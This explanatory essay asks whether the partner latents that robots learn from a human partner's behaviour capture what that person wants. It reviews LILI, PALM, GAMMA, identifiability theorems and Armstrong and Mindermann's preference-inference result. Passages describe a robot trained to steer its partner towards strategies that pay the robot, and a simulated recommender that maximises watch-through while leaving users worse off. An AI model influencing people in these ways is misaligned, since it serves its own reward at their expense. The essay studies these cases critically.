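# Do a robot's learned codes for its human partner represent what the person wants?

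## How robots learn a code for their human partner, and what the code might mean

Robots that work repeatedly with the same person, in a kitchen or on a factory floor, do better when they can anticipate what that person will do. In one family of robot-learning methods, the robot computes a short vector of numbers from its partner's past behaviour and uses it to predict or respond to that partner. This vector is a *partner latent* ("latent" because nobody observes it directly). Roboticists also call it a latent strategy, a latent intent or an embedding. The different names reflect a disagreement about whether the numbers capture what the person wants. Some designers think they do, while others claim only that the numbers help the robot.

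Suppose a woman and a household robot put away the shopping together every week. She fills the lower shelves and leaves the top shelf to the robot, and after a month the robot predicts this almost perfectly. She may like the arrangement, or she may have a sore shoulder and be unable to reach that high. She may have fallen into a routine when the robot arrived and kept it long after she stopped caring either way. She may be worn out by the time she reaches the last bag, or she may never have looked up. In every case, the robot records that she doesn't use the top shelf.

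Her *preference* is what she wants from the task or from the robot, as distinct from what she does. Her report of it, whether in words, in ratings or by choosing between options the robot shows her, is a *stated preference*. Engineers usually replace preferences with a *reward function*, a rule that scores outcomes. For example, in a driving study in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), the robot assumed that the human driver gains points for forward speed and loses 100 for a collision. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The woman's policy is to put tins on the low shelf nearly always and on the top shelf almost never, and it would be the same whichever explanation were true. The *planner*, which links the reward function to the policy, is the process that turns what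 a person wants into what they do, mistakes and limits included.

The other explanations are skill, habit, fatigue and attention. *Skill* is what a person is able to do, and how fast or precisely, so the sore shoulder falls under skill. A *habit* is an action that a familiar situation triggers whether or not the person still wants its outcome. *Fatigue* is when earlier effort temporarily reduces what a person can do or makes further effort harder. *Attention* is which features of the task the person takes into account while acting. For example, a woman who never looks up isn't taking the top shelf into account.

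*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same household, in which a person leaves a bulky object to the robot, either as a deliberate strategy or because they cannot carry it. The paper distinguishes capabilities, which determine what behaviours are feasible, from preferences, which help explain which feasible behaviour the partner picks. The distinction matters because a robot that mistakes inability for choice may give its partner a job the partner cannot do.

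The same ambiguity arises between two robots. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of robots carrying an object together, one of which has a hidden fault, such as a joint that moves too slowly. A demonstration of what the faulty robot did doesn't establish what it could have done. The healthy robot may also compensate for the fault, which makes it harder to see in the faulty robot's own movements. Similarly, if the kitchen robot always takes the top shelf, the woman has no occasion to show whether she can reach it. Both projects give the robot the goal in advance and have it work out the partner's abilities, so a robot that must also learn the goal has a harder task.

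### Training a partner latent

Most of the methods follow the same scheme. The robot first stores a stretch of past interaction. A neural network, the *encoder*, compresses that history into the vector z. A second network, the *decoder*, takes z and the current situation and predicts what comes next. The training program compares the prediction with what did come next and adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

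The vector is too small to hold the whole history. Training leads the encoder to keep whatever information lowers the prediction error and drop the rest, and nobody assigns a meaning to any of the vector's numbers.

The method that set the pattern for much of this work is LILI, short for Learning and Influencing Latent Intent, which Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, introduced. Their running example is an autonomous car that meets the same commuter every day and tries to slow her down before roadworks. The first time the car brakes, she brakes too. If it brakes for no visible reason, she drives round it the next day. LILI therefore treats the partner's strategy as fixed within one interaction and free to change before the next, partly in response to what the robot did. The encoder takes the robot's experience of the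 previous interaction, written τ^(i−1), and outputs z^i, a guess at the strategy the partner will follow this time. In the published version z has eight numbers. Training adjusts the encoder's weights φ and the decoder's weights ψ to maximise

$$\sum_{i=2}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log p_{\phi,\psi}\left(s^{i}_{t+1},\,r^{i}_{t}\mid s^{i}_{t},\,a^{i}_{t},\,\tau^{i-1}\right)$$

Here i counts interactions and t counts time steps within one. The robot is in state s, takes action a, moves to the next state and collects reward r. The formula's value is large when the two networks assign high probability to the next state and reward that followed, given the robot's present state and action and its experience from the previous interaction.

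The states and actions in the formula are the robot's own, and r is the score its designers gave it for its own task. The formula includes neither the partner's actions nor any score for how things went from her side. She affects it only by changing where the robot ends up and how many points it gets. In the kitchen, a LILI-style robot that earns a point for each item it shelves would need z to encode that the top shelf will be empty when it gets there. That z would lower the error by the same amount whether the woman left the shelf empty because she had a sore shoulder or because she had a firm opinion about who should shelve the tea.

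The robot's policy, π(a | s, z), chooses actions based on both the current state and the predicted strategy, z, so on the same road the robot may brake gently for one predicted driver and hard for another. The robot learns this policy by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to increase reward. One part of the reinforcement learner, the critic, estimates how much reward the robot can expect from a given state and action. Xie and colleagues use the critic's errors to adjust the encoder too, so training shapes z both to predict the robot's states and rewards and to help estimate its future reward.

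The policy is also trained to maximize total reward over many interactions, so the robot can benefit from steering its partner towards strategies that earn it more reward. Xie and colleagues showed this with two robot arms playing air hockey. The learning robot blocked shots and got a bonus for blocks on the left. Its opponent aimed away from wherever the last block had been. A blocker moving at random stopped 18% of shots, and one that learned without any partner latent stopped 44%. LILI stopped 91%, and its full version also led the opponent to shoot left 41% of the time. Against a human expert who aimed by the same rule, a version of LILI not trained to influence its opponent blocked 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 for the learner without a latent.

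These are good results, but they provide very little evidence that the vector represents what a partner wants. The opponent followed a rule and had no preference for the left or any other side, yet a vector that anticipated the rule improved results by 47 percentage points. A partner latent can therefore be very useful even when the partner has no preference for it to represent.

Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) followed up on LILI in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*. They kept LILI's training objective but made the robot's reward depend directly on z. The reward is a weighted average of the task reward and a stability reward, which is the negative of the distance between the partner's latest z and the one before, so the robot gets more reward when the partner's code changes less. This is sensible engineering, because a partner who keeps switching strategy is hard to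 learn from. But in the kitchen, such a robot would get a higher stability reward in the weeks the woman kept leaving the top shelf alone than in the week she changed her mind.

### States, rewards or actions

Methods in this family differ mainly in what the decoder has to predict. Losey, one of LILI's designers, writes in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* that what z represents depends on what goes into the encoder and what the decoder is trained to recover. In his group's early work the decoder predicted the robot's rewards, and in later work it predicted the human's future actions. RILI, a successor to LILI presented in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022), still relies only on the robot's own states, actions and rewards.

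Predicting the partner's actions looks like a step closer to the person. PALM, a method for robots that help people with limited movement, takes that step. Its designers, He, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks*, had a practical reason. LILI and RILI need to see rewards, and a robot that meets a new patient does not know what would count as a reward for that patient. It can see the patient move. PALM's encoder therefore reads a few recent time steps, outputs a z of four numbers, and trains together with its decoder to minimise

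$$\lVert D_{\phi}(z)-a^{H}_{t+1}\rVert^{2}+c_{KL}\cdot KL$$

The first term is the squared difference between the person's next movement and the decoder D's prediction of it. The second is a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard bell-curve distribution, so that people who behave alike tend to get similar codes.

He and colleagues explain the intuition that if z lets the decoder predict what the person does next, then z holds sufficient information about the person's policy. They compare z to a dimensionality reduction of human policies, which replaces a very complicated rule with a few numbers. This seems right, but a policy describes what someone does, and the woman's policy was identical under all five explanations. Inferring the preference from the policy takes a further argument, and a formal result shows that prediction alone cannot supply it.

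Other recent methods also predict actions. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents GAMMA, which learns z by predicting a player's next move in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game that is a standard test of teamwork. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, which learns from recorded play between artificial agents and predicts the next several actions in a harder version of the game.

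None of these training schemes includes a preference label, a person's report of what they wanted, so training can't correct the weights for getting that wrong. PALM comes closest to an exception. It trains with *simulated partners*, programs that play the human's part with goals and abilities the experimenter sets, and the robot and its partner share one reward function. Because the encoder trains jointly with the robot's policy, some signal about what the simulated person needs reaches z. That signal stops when a new user arrives, because the robot then sees no reward.

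Some robots learn from preference labels. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes PREC, a method that collects binary preference labels from many users. Even PREC trains its encoder without the labels, to keep out their noise, then uses them to group the users and fit a reward function to each group. The labels provide a check on PREC's reward functions, and LILI and GAMMA have no equivalent.

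### What the designers claim

Xie and colleagues say LILI learns to influence the other agent "without recovering or accessing the other agent's reward function", and they leave adapting to people's needs and preferences to future work. By their account, then, z represents strategy, although the word "intent" in the method's name suggests something more.

He and colleagues go further, writing that PALM's latent space captures the underlying structure of the training humans' preferences and strategies. The TALENTS paper likewise says that predicting several actions ahead yields a representation of the agent's long-term intent. Liang and colleagues are more cautious and openly describe a mixture. They write that GAMMA's latent can be regarded as encoding a person's "strategy, intention, experience, or style", and elsewhere they list skill level and reaction speed.

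These claims are hard to take at face value because PALM and GAMMA train on almost the same objective. Both predict the partner's next action from a compressed history, with the same kind of penalty on the code. If one code captures preferences and the other a blend of style, skill and reaction speed, the difference must come from the people in the data or the situations they faced, since the objective doesn't produce it. The codes may also differ only in how the designers chose to describe them.

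Sagheb and colleagues, who survey methods of this kind, say the latent could be the person's willingness to adapt, their strategy, or their reward or preferences. In their notation, the person's true policy depends on the parameters of the person's reward function and the whole history of the interaction. The robot's model of that policy replaces those parameters with z, which is ambiguous because it also has to account for whatever else the model leaves out.

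Newer systems still describe their codes with words like "intent", "strategy" and "belief". *Learning to Assist* (2026), on robots that help with assembly work, conditions the robot's actions on the human's "latent collaborative intent", which the robot must infer from context such as an outstretched hand. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) splits the latent into a strategy that changes quickly and a belief that changes slowly. But how fast something changes is an imperfect guide to what it is. Fatigue can come and go within an afternoon and a bad shoulder can last as long as a belief, though neither is a strategy or a belief.

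### Three possible answers

A partner latent might be a *preference estimate*, in which case it should change when the woman changes her mind about the top shelf but not when her shoulder heals.

The vector might instead be a *mixture* of information about what she wants, her shoulder, her routine and her tiredness. It would then shift when any of these changed. It would still contain her preference, and another model with the right extra data might be able to separate that preference from the rest.

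The code might also be only a *summary*, a compressed record of behaviour that helps with prediction but contains no information about causes beyond what the behaviour reveals. Schrum, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility for skill in *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling*. They wanted a code for a driver's lasting ability, separate from performance on a given lap, which fatigue or risk-taking can raise or lower. They warn that a persistent code for each person could simply summarise average behaviour or preferred driving style instead of skill. The same warning applies to preferences. If the code is only a summary, a woman who chooses to leave the top shelf and a woman who cannot reach it get the same vector until some situation in the data makes them act differently, and no further model could tell them apart from the vector alone.

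A robot could work equally well with any of the three until something in the kitchen changes. If the woman's shoulder heals, and she had wanted to arrange that shelf herself all along, a robot working from a summary will still get to the shelf before she does.

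## Why accurate prediction does not reveal what a person wants

*Predictive fit* is how closely a model's predictions match behaviour outside its training data. A robot with excellent predictive fit in the kitchen can predict which shelf the woman will use before she gets there, but this does not show that its partner latent represents what she wants. Many different codes yield the same predictions, and many different preferences yield the same behaviour. The first problem is fairly mild because the right extra data can often resolve it afterwards. The second would remain even if the robot could predict everything she will ever do.

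### Many codes, one prediction

Suppose the robot's code for the woman has two numbers, and that by luck the first tracks how much she cares about the top shelf and the second how high she can reach. Now replace the pair with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. Both new numbers mix caring with reaching. If the decoder gets one extra step that undoes the mixing, its predictions stay exactly the same. This works for any invertible function f:

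$$z' = f(z), \qquad D'(z') = D\left(f^{-1}(z')\right) = D(z)$$

Here D is the original decoder and D′ is the adjusted one. Training scores only the decoder's output, so prediction error gives no reason to favour z over z′. In statistical terms, the axes of z are not *identifiable*, which means the data do not determine them uniquely under the stated assumptions.

The bell-curve penalty in PALM and GAMMA rules out some choices of f, but not rotations or reflections, such as taking the sum and the difference, because a standard bell curve in two dimensions looks the same after any of them.

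The problem also arises with distributions other than bell curves. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that for any latent made of two or more independent factors, infinitely many invertible functions leave its distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. The original and scrambled latents then generate identical data. A method that separated the factors correctly in one case would therefore entangle them in the other, and nobody could tell from the data which case applied. A follow-up, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), points out that infinite data would not help.

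Locatello and colleagues also ran experiments, training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets whose true factors they knew. The random starting point and the tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without labels. Their theorem covers arbitrary data, and they note that real data may have structure that pushes a learner towards giving each factor its own axis. The encoder in the kitchen might therefore end up with one axis for caring and one for reaching, but its predictive accuracy would not be evidence that it had.

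Training may not settle even the overall layout of the codes, meaning which people end up near which. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied a class of models that includes many classifiers and language models. When two such models assign exactly the same probabilities, and their internal vectors are varied enough, those vectors match up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch or rotate the layout but cannot reshuffle it. This guarantee no longer holds when the probabilities are only nearly the same. Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models with steadily closer predictions. The divergence between the predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the correlation between the models' internal vectors never rose above 0.001.

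They found something similar in image classifiers trained in the ordinary way. Two runs of the same classifier reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, yet one run placed trucks between cars and ships in its learned layout, while the other placed them between cars and horses. The runs disagreed noticeably on individual images, so their overall performance was nearly equal but their predictions were not. In synthetic tests, wider networks learned more similar layouts, which is somewhat reassuring for people who build large models.

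Partner latents usually feed a more flexible decoder than the decoders that theorem covers, so even the guarantee for exact matches may not hold. Two robots trained on the same hundred households might predict equally well while one places the woman's code near those of people with bad shoulders and the other places it near those of people who are particular about their tea. An engineer who drew conclusions about her from the people near her in either layout could easily be interpreting an accident of training.

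Still, an invertible scrambling destroys no information, so z′ contains everything z did, and a second model trained on labelled examples could in principle extract it. Meaningless axes are therefore only a nuisance for a designer who just wants to know whether the woman's preference is somewhere in the code. The more serious worry is that her preference may never have entered the code, because it made no difference to anything the robot saw.

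### Two mugs

Suppose the woman owns two mugs, A on a high shelf and B on the counter. Over many mornings, she takes A 27% of the time and B the rest.

To connect choices with preferences, economists and roboticists often use the logit rule, under which people usually pick the better option and sometimes don't. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how both fields infer preferences from behaviour, show that the two arrived at the same formula separately. With two options it is

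$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

where d, the log-odds of choosing A, is the advantage of A over B. At d = 0 she is equally likely to take either mug.

She may prefer B, with d = −1, which gives 27%. Or she may prefer A by 1, but having to reach for it lowers its value to her by 2, so d is again −1. Or she may strongly prefer A and take it on 90% of the mornings when she notices it, but notice it on only 30% of mornings and take B on the rest, which also gives 27% (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27).

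The usual score for a prediction is the log loss: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, averaged over all the choices. The unit is the nat, and lower is better. A robot that gives mug A a 27% chance every morning scores

$$-0.27\ln 0.27 - 0.73\ln 0.73 \approx 0.58$$

No model can beat this score without some clue about the particular morning. All three explanations reach it because they make the same prediction. Their predictions would differ only if somebody put both mugs on the counter, in plain view and within easy reach.

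| Explanation | Takes A from the high shelf | Best loss (nats) | Takes A when both are in plain reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers B | 27% | 0.58 | 27% |
| Prefers A, but reaching is costly | 27% | 0.58 | 73% |
| Strongly prefers A, but seldom notices it | 27% | 0.58 | 90% |

An aversion to reaching can reasonably be called a preference, and economists often include such costs in the reward function. But when a robot hands her a mug, she doesn't have to reach, so the right choice depends on her other preferences about the mugs, which differ between the first two rows.

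Watching her for longer does not help if different preferences would produce the same observations. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that applies here. Suppose two worlds produce the same observations, but she would rather have A in one and B in the other. If a procedure based on those observations outputs "A" with probability q, it is right with probability q in the first world and at most 1 − q in the second. Those two numbers can't both be above one half, and observing ten thousand more breakfasts from the same shelf would not change that. The paper adds that this does not make personal preferences unlearnable, but more of the same data cannot replace a kind of information the record lacks.

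The same reasoning applies to the partner latent, because the encoder computes it from the history alone. Three women, one for each row of the table, would get the same pattern of codes. In that kitchen, the code therefore only summarizes the history, however large the network is and however accurate its predictions are.

An analyst who doesn't know about this problem won't discover it by fitting a reward function, because some reward function always fits perfectly. Rawat and Rust construct one by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of its probability. For the mugs, that gives −1.31 for A and −0.31 for B, a difference of 1 in favour of B. This is the first explanation again, so if either of the others is true, the analyst is wrong about the person's favourite mug despite the perfect fit.

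Real kitchens vary more than this one. Some mornings mug A will be on the counter because somebody has just washed it, and her choices then will start to show which explanation is right. Keeping the difference between the explanations can help an encoder trained on such data predict what she does. This raises the question of whether enough variety would eventually settle what she wants.

### Any preference fits any behaviour

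Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even perfect prediction of a person's actions would not reveal what the person wants. They assume an observer who has complete knowledge of the environment and of the person's policy π, which describes how the person acts in every situation that could arise. No robot will know this much. The observer can already predict every action, so watching the person any longer would add nothing.

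They then divide the person into two parts. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner p takes a reward function as its input and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with what the observer knows if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

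Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call the proof trivial, but a good deal follows from it. Complete knowledge of the woman's behaviour rules out no preference at all. She might love mug A, hate it or care only about the colour of the ceiling, and for each of these some planner turns that preference into exactly what she does. Anyone who rejects the ceiling theory does so because of a belief about how people turn wants into actions, and that belief did not come from the record of her actions. In probabilistic terms, the likelihood of her behaviour given a preference is

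$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

and this has no value until somebody supplies P(p), the probability of each planner.

A robot that does not know what a person wants can serve that person very badly. Regret is the gap between the best achievable score and the score that a course of action gets. Using an earlier result on corrupted reward signals, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a robot decides to do, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function. The robot cannot rule out that function by watching the woman, because every reward function is compatible with her behaviour.

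### Why simplicity does not rescue the inference

The planner in the proof is absurd, and most people would want to throw it out for being contrived. Scientists routinely deal with this kind of thing by preferring simpler explanations. The main result of the paper is that a general preference for simplicity doesn't do the job here, and it rests on three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy:

- The planner always returns π, and the reward function is zero everywhere. The woman wants nothing and goes through the motions.
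- The planner picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. She wants to do precisely what she does, slips included.
- The planner picks the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, and the reward function is the negative of the one just described. She loathes everything she does and does it every time.

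A robot that believed the first would conclude that nothing it did could matter to her, while one that believed the second would help her keep the top shelf empty even after her shoulder had healed.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. For any compatible pair, running p on R produces the policy, so the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Building each degenerate pair from the policy takes only a few extra lines of code, so each is at most a small constant more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

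The true pair also has an opposite. For any planner p, define a planner −p that flips the sign of whatever reward function it receives and then does what p would do. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

If a woman's preferences were the exact reverse of what they are, and she always acted against them, she would behave just as she does now. Favoring the simpler explanation does little to rule this out, because a program that describes her this way needs only two extra minus signs, one on her preferences and one on how she acts on them.

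A sensible person's behavior can fit two opposite sets of preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him with a big win, and has judged from his manner that he has the one hand that beats hers. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in that round, and both versions of Alice act sensibly on what they believe. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that watching her in other games would normally settle which is right, but only because observers already assume so much about people.

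The simplicity result has a weakness because a program's length depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the true pair is the single character "0" and every rival is very long. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as one likes, depending on the languages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the theorem to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as flipping a sign, take only short programs.

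That restriction is sensible, but small constants can matter more than "comparable complexity" suggests. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, so a ten-bit advantage means odds of about a thousand to one. The theorem therefore establishes that which explanation the prior favors can depend on a few bits, and that changing the programming language can shift those bits either way. It doesn't establish that a simplicity prior must favor the wrong explanation.

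The paper also conjectures that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Its evidence is that human irrationality is intricate, that people and cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has yet found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour. This evidence does not quite establish the conjecture, because her real wants and limits can be very complicated and still be part of the shortest program that generates her behaviour, which is complicated too. If so, the true pair would be among the simplest candidates, in a near tie with its own negative and with the three degenerate pairs. That would be better than the true pair losing outright, but it would still be a poor basis for letting a robot act.

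Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann count running time as well as length, and the degenerate pairs stay competitive, though two of them do so only if the planner can read a reward function's source code. The small size of z and the bell-curve penalty are also a kind of preference for simplicity, but they encourage a compact description of behaviour, which doesn't distinguish between the rows of the mug table any more than a long one does.

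People often infer each other's wants correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what others are likely to want and what sort of mistakes they make, which are not themselves learned from observation. Preferences become identifiable again if a robot is given the right assumptions or extra kinds of data, but the assumptions have to suit the person. Most methods for inferring rewards assume the person acts close to optimally, which poorly describes someone in her first month with a new robot. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning their task. It proves guarantees for several ways of inferring what such a person wants, and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

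### When prediction is enough

A roboticist could accept this argument and still see no reason to change methods. To avoid bumping into a colleague who always walks round the left side of the table, a robot needs to know that he goes left, but not why. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) makes the general case for this view. It presents ToMnet, a neural network that compresses an agent's past episodes into a short "character embedding" and uses it to predict what the agent does next, much as partner-latent methods do. Citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the paper argues that the measure of people's understanding of one another is how useful it is for prediction and planning, not how closely it matches the mechanisms inside other people's heads.

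For a large class of tasks, a robot seems able to do well without knowing what its partner wants. LILI did well at air hockey against an opponent with no preferences to discover. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) make this point precise in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They collect all the reward functions that fit the data into a "feasible set" and ask how much a robot could lose in a given application if any one of them were the true one. If the application is to imitate the observed policy in the same environment, a perfect copy loses nothing under any reward function in the set, even though the data don't determine which one is true.

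The robot's predictions stay accurate in such cases because it keeps behaving as it did when the data were collected. It learned to predict what the woman does when A is on the high shelf and the robot leaves it there. If the robot starts lifting A down for her every morning, it changes what she can easily do, and its data include no mornings like that. If it still predicts 27%, its loss rises from 0.58 nats to 1.04 if she preferred A all along and disliked reaching, or to 1.21 if she had merely failed to notice A. Predicting 50% would give a loss of 0.69. The robot can retrain on the new mornings, and LILI-style robots do learn from new interactions as they go, but until it retrains, its own help will make its predictions confidently wrong.

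Economists have argued about this since at least the 1970s, when Robert Lucas warned that statistical summaries of behaviour are poor guides to what people will do under a new policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data are almost no help in predicting the effects of a tax cut. Researchers had to estimate what car buyers want and compute their responses from that. Rawat and Rust add that a statistical summary can still predict the effect of a change if similar changes have happened often enough before, and that some predictions about new conditions are the same under every reward function that fits the data. A robot that has sometimes left A on the counter and sometimes on the shelf is therefore in a much better position to predict its partner's response to a change than one that has always done the same thing.

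Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove a related limit for AI agents, even when the observer sees the quantity that the agent is trying to maximise. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned how each works on ordinary patients. It then has to treat patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds fixed. Two internal models of the disease match everything the AI has done and seen so far, but one makes the first treatment best for these patients and the other makes the second best, so the observer can't rule out either choice. In general, ruling out a choice is easier when the new condition was already common in the old data, which agrees with what the economists found.

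Bellot and colleagues also begin from Dennett, and they illustrate his view with a hibernating bear. Describing the bear as if it believed that cold brings a shortage of food is useful because it helps people predict what bears will do as the climate changes. On this reading, Dennett's standard includes prediction under conditions that have not occurred yet. That is a harder test than predicting more mornings of the same kind, and unlike those mornings, it would distinguish between the three explanations of the mugs.

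Accurate prediction is also not enough for a robot to decide what would be good for a person. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a video recommender whose users each have ten numbers, five for what they enjoy and five for the tricks, such as cliff-hangers, that keep them watching. When a recommender was given all ten and picked the video each user was most likely to finish, users finished about 77% of the time but were left worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of about −2.4. When it picked what users would most enjoy, they finished only 46% of the time, but their average score was about +3. This toy model assumes that the tricks give no pleasure. But all ten numbers enter the formula for watching in the same way, so a system that learned them from viewing habits still could not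 distinguish the five for enjoyment from the five for tricks.

When the ambiguity does matter, Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. Suppose a robot must hand the woman one of her mugs, and the log-odds measure how much she cares which one she gets. Handing her A causes a loss of 1 if she really prefers B, and no loss otherwise. Handing her B causes a loss of 1 if she had chosen it because A was harder to reach, and about 2.2 if she had seldom noticed A. The worst loss is smaller for A, so the robot should hand her A, although a robot that copied her past choices would hand her B nearly three times out of four.

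## Assumptions and extra data that make preferences recoverable

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is compatible with any preference, so a robot needs more than a record of what the woman does to learn what she wants. In Lazzati and Metelli's account, each piece of evidence, together with an assumption connecting it to her wants, allows some reward functions and excludes others, and the true one should lie where the allowed sets overlap. In the example of the two mugs, one trustworthy remark that she prefers A would reduce the worst possible loss from handing her A from 1 to 0. But such evidence isn't always available, and a false assumption can exclude the true reward function, leaving the robot to choose among wrong ones.

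### Assuming that people are nearly rational

The standard remedy is to assume a planner. Most methods for *inverse reinforcement learning* (inferring a reward function from behaviour) assume that people act optimally or follow a version of the logit rule. Both assumptions work poorly when people make systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. She may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A robot that expects only random errors cannot tell which explanation is right.

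Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, so a robot can pool evidence across those tasks. They note that this doesn't avoid the impossibility result, because the reversed planner and preferences would still fit every task. They therefore also assumed either that the robot knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

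The test used simulated walkers on random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some walkers looked only a few steps ahead, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and some gave in to a small reward on the way to a large one. Each type also had a noisy version. The planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward function and produced a policy. Once the network is trained, the robot can infer a walker's reward function by holding the network fixed and adjusting the reward function until the network's output matches what the walker did.

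Algorithm 1 trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. Algorithm 2, which had no known rewards, first trained the network to copy a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and rewards together to fit the real walkers. To score a method, Shah and colleagues planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured what share of the maximum true reward the plan earned. Averaged over twelve kinds of walker, Algorithm 1 scored 89.5% and Algorithm 2 scored 86.4%. The same network scored 79.7% when the walkers were assumed to follow the logit rule and 67.0% when they were assumed to be optimal.

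The 2019 paper still concluded that the loss from the network's mediocre planning far outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. With an optimal walker, an exact planning program earned 98.1% and Algorithm 1 only 86.9%. The paper's appendix seems to me more encouraging.

The exact program did better than Algorithm 1 with most walkers who made no random errors, but with a noisy version of the optimal walker, it earned 8.7% while Algorithm 1 earned 91.4%. People make random errors, so a learned planner may work better with them.

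The appendix also compares how well each method predicted the walkers' moves on new maps, with the same rewards but different walls. These are the figures for the optimal walker:

| How the robot got its planner | Moves predicted | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning program | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Learned jointly with the rewards, from a near-optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
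| Learned jointly with the rewards, from a random start | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The method that best predicted the walker's moves recovered almost nothing of what the walker wanted. A likely reason is that the "reward" map held what the planner network needed for prediction, but in a form only that network could use. A partner latent works in a very similar way. Several moves are often equally good, so accuracy is an imperfect measure, and the exact program's low accuracy doesn't make it a bad planner. Even so, choosing among these methods by predictive fit would have selected the one that was worst at recovering preferences.

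Both algorithms still assume that the person plans the same way in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may have rules of thumb for particular kinds of task. In the kitchen, a robot might know what the woman wants on evenings when she follows a recipe, but she may cook much more carefully than she puts away tins, so what it learns about her planning from one task may not apply to the other.

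A designer can also make assumptions about the preferences themselves. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, assume a logit planner and allow the reward function to change over time. Infinitely many changing reward functions then fit the same policy, so they look for the one that changes least often, or the one that needs the fewest features. This is sensible for someone whose taste in mugs stays the same from one hour to the next. But because the planner is fixed, the method cannot represent fatigue. If she tires halfway through the shopping and behaves differently, it can only attribute the change to her rewards.

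### Attaching the wants to the behaviour

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, do without a model of the planner. They collect behaviour from many tasks, label each task with its true rewards, and train a network to go straight from one to the other:

$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(g(s, f(\tau)) - R(s)\right)^2\right]$$

Here τ is the recorded behaviour, f is the encoder, and g is the decoder, which uses the encoder's vector to predict the reward R(s) of any situation s. The design is almost the same as that of a partner latent, except that the decoder has to predict rewards instead of the next action. Training therefore pushes the encoder to keep whatever in the behaviour reveals the person's goal.

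Given unlimited data, a flexible enough network and training that finds the best fit, the method's predicted reward is guaranteed to converge to the average of the true rewards associated with the observed behaviour. A robot that plans for this average does as well as possible given that behaviour.

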